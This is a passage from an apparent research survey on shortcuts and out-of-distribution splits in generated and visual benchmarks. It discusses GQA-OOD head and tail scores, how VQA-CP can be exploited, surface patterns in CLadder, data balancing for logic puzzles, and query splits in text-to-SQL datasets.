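| MMN | 55.5 | 48.0 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 | 7.9 |

Every model did worse on the tail, but the size of the drop depends on how it is measured. Kervadec and colleagues divide the gap between the head and tail scores by the tail score, which gives 45% for the LSTM and 16% for LXMERT. In percentage points, however, LXMERT has a larger gap than the baseline that always gives the most common answer. Reporting both the head and tail scores is safer than reducing them to one number.

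A comparison with the LSTM, which sees only the question, supports the critique. LXMERT scored 22.9 points higher than the LSTM on the head and 25.8 points higher on the tail. All five models that use the image beat the LSTM by more on the tail than on the head, so a model could get more of its head score than its tail score without using the image.

The tail score also includes some correct guesses made without the image. The LSTM, which sees only the question, got 24% of the tail questions right. A question's wording gives clues that its local group doesn't capture, and some questions even name the possible answers. For example, one tail question asks whether a shirt is brown or blue, so guessing between the two would be right half the time. Tail accuracy therefore needs a blind baseline as much as overall accuracy does.

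Kervadec and colleagues say that LXMERT loses about 10 points on rare answers, since it scored 59.6% on GQA and 49.8% on the GQA-OOD tail. But it scored 54.6% on all GQA-OOD questions, head and tail together, so 5.0 points of the loss come from the choice of question groups and 4.8 from testing only answers that are rare within their group.

The GQA-OOD paper also concludes that MMN struggles more with rare answers than LXMERT, although the two score the same on GQA. MMN scored 1.8 points lower than LXMERT on the tail, but it also scored 2.2 points lower on the head. With 1,063 tail questions, the standard error of each tail score is about 1.5 points. These numbers don't show that MMN is particularly weak on rare answers.

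The paper also tries to separate reasoning from guessing. It counts a correct rare answer as a sign of reasoning, and a common answer to a question whose correct answer is rare as a sign of bias. By this rule, LXMERT seems to reason on yes-or-no questions and choices between two options, and to rely more on bias in open questions. However, guessing works best on yes-or-no and two-option questions, and the rule counts a lucky guess as reasoning.

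### How much of the gap comes from poor eyesight

LXMERT gave a head answer to 25% of validation questions with a tail answer, and to 42% of those with the rarest answers. These errors look like guesses, and a model may guess because it can't recognize enough of the image to answer any other way.

Kervadec and colleagues tested this with a small model that gets the objects, attributes and relations from GQA's annotations instead of the photograph. Its accuracy barely changed as they narrowed the tail to rarer answers, while the ordinary models' accuracy fell steeply. They take this as evidence that a model with perfect visual input can learn to reason while relying much less on bias.

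When a model's perception is unreliable, the common answer can be the better guess even if the object looks like the rare one. Suppose 80 of 100 apples are red and 20 are green, and a model perceives either colour correctly 75% of the time. Of the 35 apples that look green to it, 15 are green and 20 are red, so red is still the better answer.

| Strategy | All | Head (red) | Tail (green) |
|---|---|---|---|
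| Always answer "red" | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Trust a view that is 75% accurate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Trust a view that is 90% accurate | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With the poorer view, a model gets its highest overall accuracy by ignoring the picture. With the better view, 18 green apples look green and only 8 red ones do, so answering according to the view gives the highest overall accuracy and the gap disappears. Training for overall accuracy can therefore produce a large gap or none, depending on how well the model recognizes color.

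*How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* (Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues, 2021) measures how perception affects accuracy. A model given perfect visual input scored 91.5% on GQA's validation questions. When such a model was given labels from an automatic object detector instead, without retraining, it scored 58.8%. Some of the drop may come from unfamiliar input, since the model had never trained on a detector's mistakes.

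They then used the perfect-sight model as a starting point for training an ordinary one. This raised the tail score from 42.9% to 48.5%, which they present as a sign that the model depends less on bias. But the head score also rose, from 49.5% to 55.5%, so the model had improved in general and the gap between the two scores had grown slightly.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found a related problem with the image features that models receive, which often lack the information needed to answer a question. As a result, methods that make a model rely on the relevant parts of an image can look ineffective. These methods did much better when the researchers corrected the evaluation.

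The perfect-sight result has a weakness because GQA's generator created the questions and answers from the same annotations that the model receives. If an annotator recorded a red apple as green, the model can answer "green" and be marked correct, while a model that uses the photograph and answers "red" is marked wrong.

Such errors lower measured accuracy most on the tail. Suppose annotators get the colour wrong for 5% of the 100 apples, recording 4 red ones as green and 1 green one as red. The data then has 77 "red" apples, 76 of them correct, and 23 "green" apples, 19 of them correct. A model that identified every apple's colour correctly from the photographs would score 99% on the head and 83% on the tail. *CHIRP* found wrong reference answers for 9 of 100 GQA questions, so annotation errors could explain part of the gap.

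Poor perception and annotation errors can also lower tail scores, so a low tail score is weaker evidence of a failure of reasoning. Overall accuracy is still an inadequate measure because it hides low tail scores, whatever their cause.

### VQA-CP and the dispute over educated guesses

VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), an older benchmark, penalizes guessing more harshly. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. For its second version, they pooled the training and validation questions of VQA v2, grouped them by their first few words and their answer, and put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. If the training set has questions that begin "What color is the" and have the answer "white", the test set has none.

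*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* illustrates the idea with bananas that are 80% yellow in training and 20% yellow in the test. The actual rule is stricter, because it puts all questions that share an opening and an answer in either training or the test. The procedure also tries to keep the test vocabulary familiar, and 99% of the content words in the test questions appear in training.

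Scores were much lower on VQA-CP than on VQA v2. The score for always giving the most common training answer for the type of question fell from 32.1% to 8.8%. A blind LSTM fell from 43.0% to 16.0%, and MCB, the winner of a 2016 competition on such questions, fell from 59.7% to 36.3%. On yes-or-no questions in VQA-CP, the LSTM scored only 35.1%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because the answers it had learned to favor in training were usually wrong in the test set.

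Agrawal and colleagues think this is a fair test because a model that answers for the right reasons should recognise a black object even if most objects in its training questions were white. Hudson and Manning object to the split because they consider an educated guess legitimate "in the absence of other information".

Much of the dispute depends on that condition. A photograph is other information, so answering "red" is unreasonable for a model with a clear view of a green apple, but reasonable for one with a poor view, as in the calculation with the 75% accurate view. VQA-CP penalizes the answer in both cases, and it also makes the usual answer a bad guess, which it would not be in ordinary use.

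GQA-OOD is a reasonable compromise. Models train on data that reflects which answers are usual, and they get credit for those answers in the head score. The tail score measures their accuracy when the usual answer is wrong.

### Exploiting a known split

VQA-CP also turned out to be easy to game. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that answer frequencies in its training and test sets are roughly inverted. If "no" is the common training answer for a type of question, "yes" is probably the common test answer. They wrote a program that uses only the opening words of the question and ignores the image. It picks an answer at random, favouring those that were rare in training for questions with the same opening words.

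This program scored 83.3% on yes-or-no questions and 49.3% on questions about numbers, more than any published method in the comparison. It scored almost zero on all other questions, because they have too many possible answers. Another trick, forbidding an ordinary BUTD model's first choice, raised the model's score on yes-or-no questions from 43.0% to 82.4%.

Few researchers set out to cheat in this way, but the usual practice encouraged it. VQA-CP has no validation set, so most developers tuned their methods on the test set and could end up with settings that reverse the training answers. They then retrained the method on VQA v2 to check that it still worked on ordinary data. The answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so the retrained method had little to reverse and the check did not reveal the damage.

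Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with their own simple method, which trains a model to avoid the correct answer when a question is paired with a random picture. It raised BUTD's VQA-CP score from 38.8% to 55.4%. On 8,000 questions held out from the training data, the same model scored 10.5 points lower than ordinary BUTD. After retraining on VQA v2, the drop appeared to be only 2.7 points.

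Even real improvements may have a different cause than their designers intended. Some methods train a model to look at the parts of an image that people consider important. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) found that pointing the model to random parts raised VQA-CP scores by a similar amount. They conclude that the methods work by keeping the model from fitting the patterns in the questions too closely.

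GQA-OOD avoids some of these problems by providing a validation set with its own head and tail, on which a developer can measure both scores without retraining. A developer could still exploit the definition of the tail. In the group of objects on walls, a model that always answers "clock" scores 40% on the tail and 0% on the head, while one that always answers "picture" scores 0% on the tail. A tail score therefore means little without the head score.

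### Three bias-reduction methods on both benchmarks

Kervadec and colleagues tried three methods that other researchers had developed with VQA-CP, adding each to BUTD:

- RUBi adds a part that sees only the question during training, so that the main model has less reason to learn from the wording. The added part is absent during the test.
- BP combines the model's predictions with the training frequencies of the answers, then drops the frequencies for the test.
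- LM is a version of BP in which the model adjusts how much the frequencies count.

| Method | VQA-CP | GQA-OOD head | GQA-OOD tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD alone | 40.1 | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| With RUBi | 44.2 | 40.8 | 35.7 |
| With LM | 52.0 | 35.9 | 32.2 |
| With BP | 39.9 | 34.5 | 30.8 |

None of the bias-reduction methods, which discourage a model from learning which answers are common, raised the tail score. LM gained 11.9 points on VQA-CP but lost 9.9 on the tail, so a good result on VQA-CP did not carry over to rare answers in GQA. Keeping RUBi's question-only part at test time brought its tail score back up to 42.1%.

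All three methods narrowed the gap between head and tail scores. With LM it shrank from 7.0 points to 3.7, because the head score fell further than the tail score. A developer who aimed only for a small gap would have preferred LM to plain BUTD, even though LM scored lower on both kinds of answer.

### Newer results

The score table on *GQA OOD*, the project's public page, lists only the models from the original paper, so it doesn't show how today's models handle rare answers. The page provides the head and tail questions in GQA's own format, so anyone who has saved a model's answers to the GQA validation questions can rescore them without running the model again.

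Recent papers often use tests other than GQA-OOD. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) uses ordinary GQA to check whether a way of adjusting a model works on data from a different source. It also calls this an out-of-distribution test, but the term here refers to the change of dataset, and the scores combine common and rare answers.

VQA-CP is also still in use. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BayesVQA*, report 62.1% on it, compared with 39.7% for BUTD. The breakdown of that gain looks familiar:

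| VQA-CP questions | BUTD | BayesVQA | Random guesses that reverse the training answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 42.3 | 89.7 | 83.3 |
| Numbers | 11.9 | 55.9 | 49.3 |
| Other | 46.1 | 49.7 | 0.0 |

Most of the improvement is on the two kinds of question that Teney and colleagues had shown to be easy to game. They recommended judging methods by the "other" questions, where eight years of work have added 3.6 points. BayesVQA's VQA-CP score can't rule out that the method reverses the training answers, though the pattern of gains doesn't prove that it does.

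Huang and colleagues also tested BayesVQA on VQA-CE, which Dancette and colleagues built to separate easy questions, where simple shortcuts work, from counterexamples, where they fail. BayesVQA scored 74.2% on the easy questions and 33.1% on the counterexamples. An earlier method, RMLVQA, had scored 68.2% and 35.0%, so BayesVQA's higher overall score came from the easy questions.

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images from 21 benchmarks, including GQA. Six current general-purpose open models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. The researchers didn't train a probe on the questions alone, so the low scores without images don't rule out patterns in the wording. The scores also don't show how a model behaves when the image is present but hard to read, which is when it is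 most likely to give the usual answer. Separate head and tail scores would help show this, but the paper doesn't report them.

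## Surface patterns in generated text reasoning problems

Text puzzles can have shortcuts as simple as those in questions about images. CLadder, a generator that Jin and colleagues released in 2023, produces yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Researchers have used its data in more than 20 other evaluations of language models, and models that write out their reasoning now regularly score above 90%. Clarke and colleagues argue that models most likely achieve such scores by using surface patterns learned in training. They found strong patterns in CLadder, but their evidence that leading models rely on them is weaker.

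### From a causal question to a comparison of two numbers

CLadder's generator starts with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. It picks one of ten question types and samples the probabilities. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a causal engine then computes the answer, and a template turns the graph and the question into English.

One type of question is about the average treatment effect, which is how much an outcome would change if everyone received a treatment instead of no one. An invented example is: "Exercise has a direct effect on sleep. For people who do not exercise, the probability of good sleep is 40%. For people who exercise, it is 65%. Will exercise increase the chance of good sleep?"

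The effect is 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25, so the answer is "yes". If the question said "decrease", the answer would be "no". A model can get both answers right by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". Clarke and colleagues plotted these two probabilities for CLadder's questions of this type. Once they separated the questions by direction, a straight line divided the "yes" answers from the "no" answers almost perfectly. They found a very similar pattern in questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, which concern only the people who received the treatment.

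In the exercise example, comparing the two numbers is also the correct calculation. This comparison can give the wrong answer when something else affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 80% of the severely ill patients but only 20% of the mildly ill patients.

| Patients | Recovery without the drug | Recovery with the drug |
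|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 80% | 90% |
| Severe illness | 30% | 40% |
| All patients | 70% | 50% |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points for both mildly and severely ill patients. But most of the patients who took it were severely ill, so their overall recovery rate is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50%. Most of those who did not take it were mildly ill, and their overall rate is 70%. A model that compares 50% with 70% will answer that the drug does harm.

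The result also depends on which numbers come first. If the question starts with the rates for mild illness, comparing 80% with 90% gives the right answer, because the drug helps both groups. This may be why the shortcut works even in CLadder questions that list as many as seven probabilities.

### Answers that the generator's settings determine

Clarke and colleagues also examined the generator's code and found other ways to predict answers:

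- The easy version of the data uses the same directions of cause and effect throughout its 37 ordinary stories, so the topic often gives the answer away. The hard version reverses the directions.
- In some graphs, two independent causes share one effect. Changing one cause can't change the other, so the treatment effect is zero whatever the probabilities are.
- Questions about collider bias ask whether one of these two causes affects the other. The answer is always "no", or "yes" if the question asks whether it does *not* affect the other. The text includes a correlation, but the generator never uses it to determine the answer.

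CLadder's answers about collider bias are correct. For example, if a college admits people who are good at either mathematics or sport, the two talents may be correlated among its students even though neither affects the other. But the generator never produces a similar question in which one thing does affect the other, so a model can score 100% on these questions by always denying the effect. This pattern looks easy to fix by mixing in questions with the opposite answer, although Clarke and colleagues say that many of CLadder's patterns seem to result from the generation process and not from easily fixed flaws.

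### What models can learn from CLadder's questions

To measure how much these patterns reveal, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest on simple features of the text. These included the question's length, some of its probabilities, whether the first probability was larger than the second, and whether certain words such as "increase" appeared. None described the causal graph. The forest scored 87% on questions it had not trained on. A second forest, which used BERT's numerical summary of each question along with the probabilities, scored 76%.

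They then fine-tuned four open language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which had probably seen little or no CLadder data. The models scored between 52.1% and 63.9% before fine-tuning. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. The small and large models improved at about the same rate, which Clarke and colleagues regard as a sign of superficial learning. This is suggestive, but the models could also have improved by learning what each of the ten question types asks for.

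In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that training on CLadder can produce a narrow skill. They fine-tuned models on CDCR, a training set built from CLadder questions with added reasoning steps. Qwen3-4B's score on CLadder rose from 71.2% to 82.0%, but its scores fell from 59.3% to 46.3% on CaLM, another causal benchmark, and from 59.3% to 32.4% on counterfactual questions about computer code. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

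### Why an earlier audit missed the pattern

According to Clarke and colleagues, Pacchiardi and colleagues had ranked CLadder among the benchmarks least vulnerable to shortcuts. Their classifier, a logistic regression on word counts or readability measures, could detect that a question contains "65%" or "increase", but it had no feature for whether one probability is larger than another.

Adding that feature would not have been enough, because switching from "increase" to "decrease" reverses the answer. If all four combinations of the two features are equally common, neither feature predicts the answer on its own, as with the wording and the lighting in the earlier cube example, so a logistic regression would still score 50%. A random forest can check one feature and then the other, and Clarke and colleagues trained theirs on both.

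The pattern in the collider-bias questions depends only on wording, so the earlier audit could have found it. But these questions make up only 4.4% of the data that Clarke and colleagues generated. Raising accuracy on them from 50% to 100% would add an easily overlooked 2.2 percentage points to the overall score, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.04.

### Removing the causal graph

Clarke and colleagues next removed parts of the questions to see whether leading models needed them. Removing the background statement, the description of the causal graph, or both lowered the accuracy of five models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Formal causal reasoning needs the graph, so they concluded that the models were unlikely to be using it.

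The small loss could also mean that most of the questions are easy to answer without the graph. Dai and colleagues call a question "causally naive" if a simpler calculation gives the right answer, such as comparing what happened to people with and without a treatment. They identify these questions with do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions:

1. Delete every arrow that leaves the treatment.
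2. Check whether any remaining path could make the treatment and the outcome statistically dependent, given whatever the question says has been observed.
3. If no such path remains, the question is naive.

In the exercise example, deleting the arrow from exercise to sleep leaves no connection between them, so the question is naive. In the drug example, severity still affects both treatment and recovery, so the raw comparison isn't enough. When Dai and colleagues generated questions from random graphs, 73.5% of the questions about average treatment effects were naive. CLadder uses different graphs, so its share may differ, but the 73.5% figure shows that naive questions can be very common unless a designer limits them.

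Without the graph, nobody can be sure that a question is naive. But a model that assumes nothing else affects the outcome will answer the naive questions correctly. Such a model might use the graph when it is provided and fall back on this assumption when it isn't. A better test would remove the graph only from questions like the drug example, where the raw comparison points in the wrong direction.

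One CLadder question, which uses made-up words, illustrates the problem. Jyka affects yupt, yupt affects kwox, and the probability of kwox is 3% with or without jyka. The task is to say whether jyka positively affects kwox through yupt, and CLadder's answer is "no". Yupt is on the only path from jyka to kwox, so the effect through yupt is the whole effect, which is zero as far as the rounded figures show. Dai and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken in listing the question as unanswerable because it gives no probabilities for yupt. Without the graph, the answer would no longer be justified, but a solver could still guess it from the two equal percentages.

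### Removing the probabilities

In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. This made the answers impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

Removing only one probability leaves a strong clue. Suppose the two numbers are independent and evenly distributed between 0% and 100%. If the remaining number is 90%, the missing one is smaller nine times out of ten. A model that always guesses the more likely order is right 75% of the time on average, even though it can no longer do the calculation. We should therefore expect a model that normally compares the two numbers correctly to score above 50% when one is missing.

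This explanation doesn't work when all the probabilities are missing. The models could then use the wording, as in the questions about collider bias, or general knowledge about the topic, such as guessing that a vaccine increases the chance of survival. The result confirms that some of CLadder's answers are predictable without the numbers. But we can't tell from this result, or from a blind model's score, whether a model uses these clues when it has the full question. Removing the probabilities lowered accuracy much more than removing the graph did, so the models did use the numbers.

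There is also some evidence that GPT-5.5 does not simply guess from the topic. With reasoning turned on, it scored 94.2% on the easy version of CLadder and 94.5% on the hard version. Cause and effect are reversed between the two versions, so a model that had memorised the usual direction for each topic should have done badly on one of them.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from questions that ask for an overall probability. On one question, GPT-5.2 was right in all 100 runs, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about zero. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time before any deletion. Such low accuracy suggests these runs did not use the model's reasoning mode, since GPT-5.2 scored 99.1% on questions of this type with that mode and 74.9% without it. The instability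 may therefore reflect how hard it is to calculate a weighted average without writing out the steps.

### Near-chance scores on CounterBench

If models had learned general causal reasoning, they should also do well on similar questions from another source. Clarke and colleagues tested this with *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,200 yes-or-no questions about made-up events. A question might state that Blaf causes Ziklo and Ziklo causes Trune, then ask whether Trune would occur without Blaf. Half of the answers are "yes" within each question type and for each number of events. Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions.

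The GPT models that Clarke and colleagues tested on CounterBench scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, but they had to answer with one word, and scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a standard prompt, 75.8% when told to work through the causal steps, and 89.4% with a more detailed method that included worked examples. Results for open models also vary with the set-up. OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B both scored 50.4% in Clarke and colleagues' study, but 58.2% and 68.3% in the study by Dai and colleagues.

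The short answers can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 scored only 50.3% even with reasoning turned on. Models may also interpret the questions differently from the benchmark's creators. Dai and colleagues point out that "Blaf causes Ziklo" need not mean that Ziklo always follows Blaf, although the expected answers seem to assume this. A model that reads the questions differently might give the same answer almost every time and score about 50%. Chen and colleagues saw this behaviour in several older models, including GPT-4o mini, which gave only one answer on four of the five question types. The share of "yes" answers from the newer models would show whether they did the same.

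It is harder to explain why the random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, far above all the GPT models. The example questions in the CounterBench paper contain at most one probability, so comparing two probabilities could not have helped. CounterBench most resembles CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which state fixed rules and ask what would have happened if one event had been different, but the forest scored only 48.6% on those questions.

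Clarke and colleagues don't identify the features responsible, but CounterBench has a pattern that a probe could use. If each event happens only when the one before it does, removing the first event prevents all the others, and the answer is "no". A "yes" usually requires an "or" or a "not" in the rules. The forest could make only limited use of this pattern, because it records whether these words appear anywhere in the question, and the standard wording often includes them regardless of the rules. Whatever the explanation, the forest's score shows that surface features also predict CounterBench's answers, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether a model uses more than such features.

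The open models fine-tuned on 4,000 CLadder examples also improved on CounterBench, from about 50% to between 59.2% and 71.5%. If the GPT models had learned the same things from CLadder, they should have beaten chance there too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the leading models don't seem to rely on the features the forest learned. This weakens their argument that exposure to CLadder explains the high scores.

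### Whether leading models learned CLadder's patterns

Language models have plausibly been trained on CLadder, since its data has been public since 2023 and is copied on many websites. Clarke and colleagues also cite a paper in which o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked. But the training data of commercial models is secret, and nobody has shown that exposure to CLadder caused their high scores. Newer models do better on CLadder, which could be due to exposure or to general progress.

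The results for individual question types provide more information. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Question type | Random forest | OLMo-3.1-32B before fine-tuning | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0 | 47.5 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| Overall probability | 93.8 | 54.5 | 90.2 | 98.8 |
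| Collider bias | 100.0 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 69.7 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 63.2 | 72.2 | 93.4 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 63.9 | 84.4 | 93.5 |

OLMo-3.1-32B scored 97.3% on questions about average treatment effects even though it had probably not seen CLadder. A model can therefore do well on these questions without having seen the benchmark, perhaps because comparing the two rates is an obvious thing to try.

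Collider bias has the simplest pattern, and the forest scored 100% on it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 69.7% with reasoning, and GPT-5.2 only 58.6%. Models that had thoroughly learned CLadder's patterns should have done much better. GPT-5.5 scored 94.5%, so the evidence differs between models.

On deterministic counterfactuals, the forest did no better than guessing, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4% with reasoning. The forest's features can't explain that score, although a more complicated pattern might. Turning on reasoning also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score by 9 points and GPT-5.2's by 15. Each model had the same training data in both modes, so exposure to that data alone can't explain these gains.

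Some of the remaining errors may come from CLadder itself. Dai and colleagues checked 50 of its questions and reported problems with eight, one of which has a wrong listed answer. In that question, 52% of cases are "zuph". The probability of "uvzi" is 58% in those cases and 23% in the others, so its overall probability is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 41.2%. CLadder's listed answer is that uvzi is more likely than not. A model that calculates correctly is therefore marked wrong, while a model trained on CLadder might learn to give the listed answer.

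A high score on CLadder is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning, since a random forest can reach 87% without it. But the experiments don't show that current models lack causal reasoning or that they used shortcuts to answer CLadder's questions. Clarke and colleagues suggest withholding generators from the public or, if that isn't practical, always comparing language models with a simple model trained on the same data. Such a comparison would have exposed the weakness of CLadder scores much earlier.

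### Balancing the number of rules in logic puzzles

Some patterns come from the subject matter rather than a particular template. In the logic puzzles that Zhang and colleagues gave to BERT, a statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. Longer rules make it less likely, because a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the first of these patterns by making "true" and "false" equally common for each number of rules. Simply discarding the surplus would have left only 339 of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, but 6,822 of the 6,860 with 38 rules. To keep the original mix of puzzle sizes, they generated 5.6 million puzzles, ten times as many as they needed, and discarded most of them. This took 20 hours on a 40-core computer. They still balanced only the puzzles with up to 80 rules, about 90% of the data.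 Going up to 110 rules would have required about 56 million puzzles.

Balancing the training data helped BERT on puzzles that needed six steps of reasoning. When trained on the original data, it scored 95.5% on original puzzles but 88.3% on balanced ones. When trained on balanced data, it scored 94.4% on the balanced puzzles, so they were not simply too hard for it. Its accuracy on six-step puzzles from the generator that chooses the answers first also rose, from 57.3% to 68.1%, which is still low. Training on a mixture of data from both generators did not solve the problem either. BERT then scored 95.6% on new six-step puzzles from the same mixture, but only 55.2% after a small change to the answer-first generator.

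Balancing several features at once is much more expensive. Suppose a share p of the puzzles with a certain combination of features has the answer "true", and p is more than one half. To get equal numbers of both answers without shrinking that group, a designer has to generate

k = 1 / (2 × (1 − p))

times as many puzzles, because the "false" ones are scarce. If 97.5% are true, k is 20.

| Features held fixed | Share with the answer "true" | Puzzles needed |
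|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts, average rule length in a narrow band | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| The same, with exactly 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times as many |

These figures are lower bounds on the work needed for balancing, since other combinations may be even less balanced. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such patterns at once is computationally infeasible. BERT's scores are weak evidence about current models, but the difficulty of balancing the data doesn't depend on the model being tested.

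The calculation assumes that the designer generates puzzles at random and discards the surplus. A generator could instead build puzzles in pairs, with the same numbers of facts and rules and the same rule lengths but opposite answers. This would balance all these features at once without discarding any puzzles. The two puzzles in a pair would still have to differ somewhere, and a model might learn to recognise how the generator makes that change.

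## Holding out whole templates or only individual items

A developer who trains a model on a generator's output can test it on items that differ from the training items in a few numbers or in almost everything. BERT, for example, did well on new logic puzzles from the generator that produced its training data, but much worse on the hardest puzzles from a second generator. A test score therefore means little unless we know how the test items differ from the training items.

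### Seven things that can be new

The table uses the warehouse puzzles as an example. The last column gives the explanation that a high score makes unlikely.

| New in the test | Example | What a high score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | A fresh draw of stock, deliveries and removals | The model recalled this item's answer |
| Slot values | Barrels, when training had only crates and sacks | It relied on particular names or numbers |
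| Combination of attributes | Barrels by ship, when training had barrels by lorry and crates by ship | It relied on values that always occurred together |
| Paraphrase | "What stock remains?" in place of "How many crates are left?" | It relied on the exact wording |
| Template | A question about the lowest stock of the week | It learned a fixed recipe for each template |
| Template family | Comparisons of two warehouses, when training had one | It learned recipes for one broad type of question |
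| Underlying rule | Crates that spoil after three days | It learned only the calculations it had practised |

A generator can put a new rule into familiar wording, or a familiar calculation into wording the model has never seen, so the rows are not strictly ordered.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the held-out items may be more difficult. To check this, a developer can train a second model on data that includes the held-out templates. If that model also does badly on them, their novelty doesn't explain the low score.

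All of this assumes someone knows what the model trained on. Testers of a commercial language model can only keep a published template out of the examples they supply, and the model may already have trained on it.

### Splitting by question or by query

The clearest case comes from text-to-SQL research, where a model turns a question such as "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Researchers used to split such data by question, putting each question in either the training set or the test set. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) pointed out that many questions need the same query with different names. Their dataset, Advising, has 4,570 questions about university courses but only 211 different queries once variables replace the names and numbers.

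They proposed a query split:

1. Replace the names and values in every query with variables.
2. Treat queries that are now identical as one query.
3. Put each query, with all its questions, into training, development or test at random.

One baseline tests how far a model could get by reusing queries. It picks a query template from the training set and marks which words of the question belong in the slots, so it can't produce a query that needs a new template. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of a more flexible neural network that writes the query piece by piece and can copy words from the question.

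| Dataset | Baseline, question split | Baseline, query split | Network, question split | Network, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 80 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| ATIS (flights) | 46 | 0 | 51 | 32 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 57 | 0 | 71 | 20 |
| Restaurants | 95 | 0 | 100 | 4 |
| Scholar (publications) | 52 | 0 | 59 | 5 |
| Academic (publications) | 0 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

The baseline always scores zero on the query split. On the question split, it beat all five other systems on Advising and came within five points of the best one on ATIS and Restaurants. If it had always chosen the right template and filled it correctly, it would have scored 100% on Advising and Restaurants, 84% on Scholar, 78% on GeoQuery and 69% on ATIS. Anyone with a generator can calculate this ceiling without training a model, by counting the test items whose templates also occur in training.

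The flexible network could in principle write new queries, but on Advising's query split, 675 of its 705 answers were existing queries with different names filled in, and they were the wrong queries. Repetition in the data doesn't explain the low scores, because accuracy on the query split stayed the same or fell when Finegan-Dollak and colleagues kept only one question per query on four of the datasets.

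They still recommend using both splits. If a dataset covers everything users will ask, the question split measures the ability that matters, which is coping with different phrasings. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) used a question split for hospital records in *EHRSQL*. They polled 222 hospital staff, turned the replies into 174 answerable question templates, and included every template in training, validation and test. T5, a small language model, answered about 95% of the answerable test questions correctly. That result is useful to a hospital whose staff ask those 174 kinds of question, but it is little evidence of how well the model would answer other kinds.

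### What counts as the same template

The network's 74% on Academic's query split shows that a new template may closely resemble those in the training set. Every question in that dataset begins with "return me", and many differ only by an extra condition. For example, a model can train on questions asking for papers by a given author, then be tested on questions asking for papers by a given author in a given journal.

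The query split masks only the values in a query, so if two queries have the same structure but use different tables and columns, one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. This is true of a query for the rivers that run through Florida and one for the cities in Alabama. GeoQuery's 246 queries have only 98 distinct structures.

In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) therefore mask table and column names as well. The river and city queries both become "select an attribute from a table where an attribute equals a value", so the split keeps them together. They applied this to PAUQ, a corrected version of the popular text-to-SQL dataset Spider, and also tried two other splits.

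| What is new in the test | T5-3B | System using GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Query structure | 73.8 | 86.0 |
| Database | 70.9 | 76.5 |
| Query length (short in training, long in test) | 28.2 | 66.4 |

These scores are much higher than those from 2018, despite the stricter masking, but the models are far larger and the scoring is more lenient, since it accepts any query that returns the right result. Somov and Tutubalina don't report results on an ordinary random split of PAUQ, so we can't tell how much the new structures lowered accuracy. The structures may not have been new to GPT-4. The researchers didn't fine-tune it but gave it five similar examples in the prompt, and its pretraining almost certainly included a great deal of SQL.

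Stricter masking also shows how few templates some large datasets have. WikiSQL, which researchers generated automatically and crowd workers then rephrased, has 80,654 questions but 488 query structures, and one structure covers more than half of the questions. ATIS has more structures, 751, with only 5,280 questions. The results of a template holdout on WikiSQL would depend mostly on whether that one structure was in the training set or the test set.

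### Counting overlap

Even a split by item can fail if the generator can produce too few distinct items. bAbI is a set of twenty generated question-answering tasks, and the items in its two spatial tasks always use the same four names. In *StepGame*, Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022) measured the overlap between the training and test sets at 23.2% for the relative-position task and 80.2% for the path-finding task.

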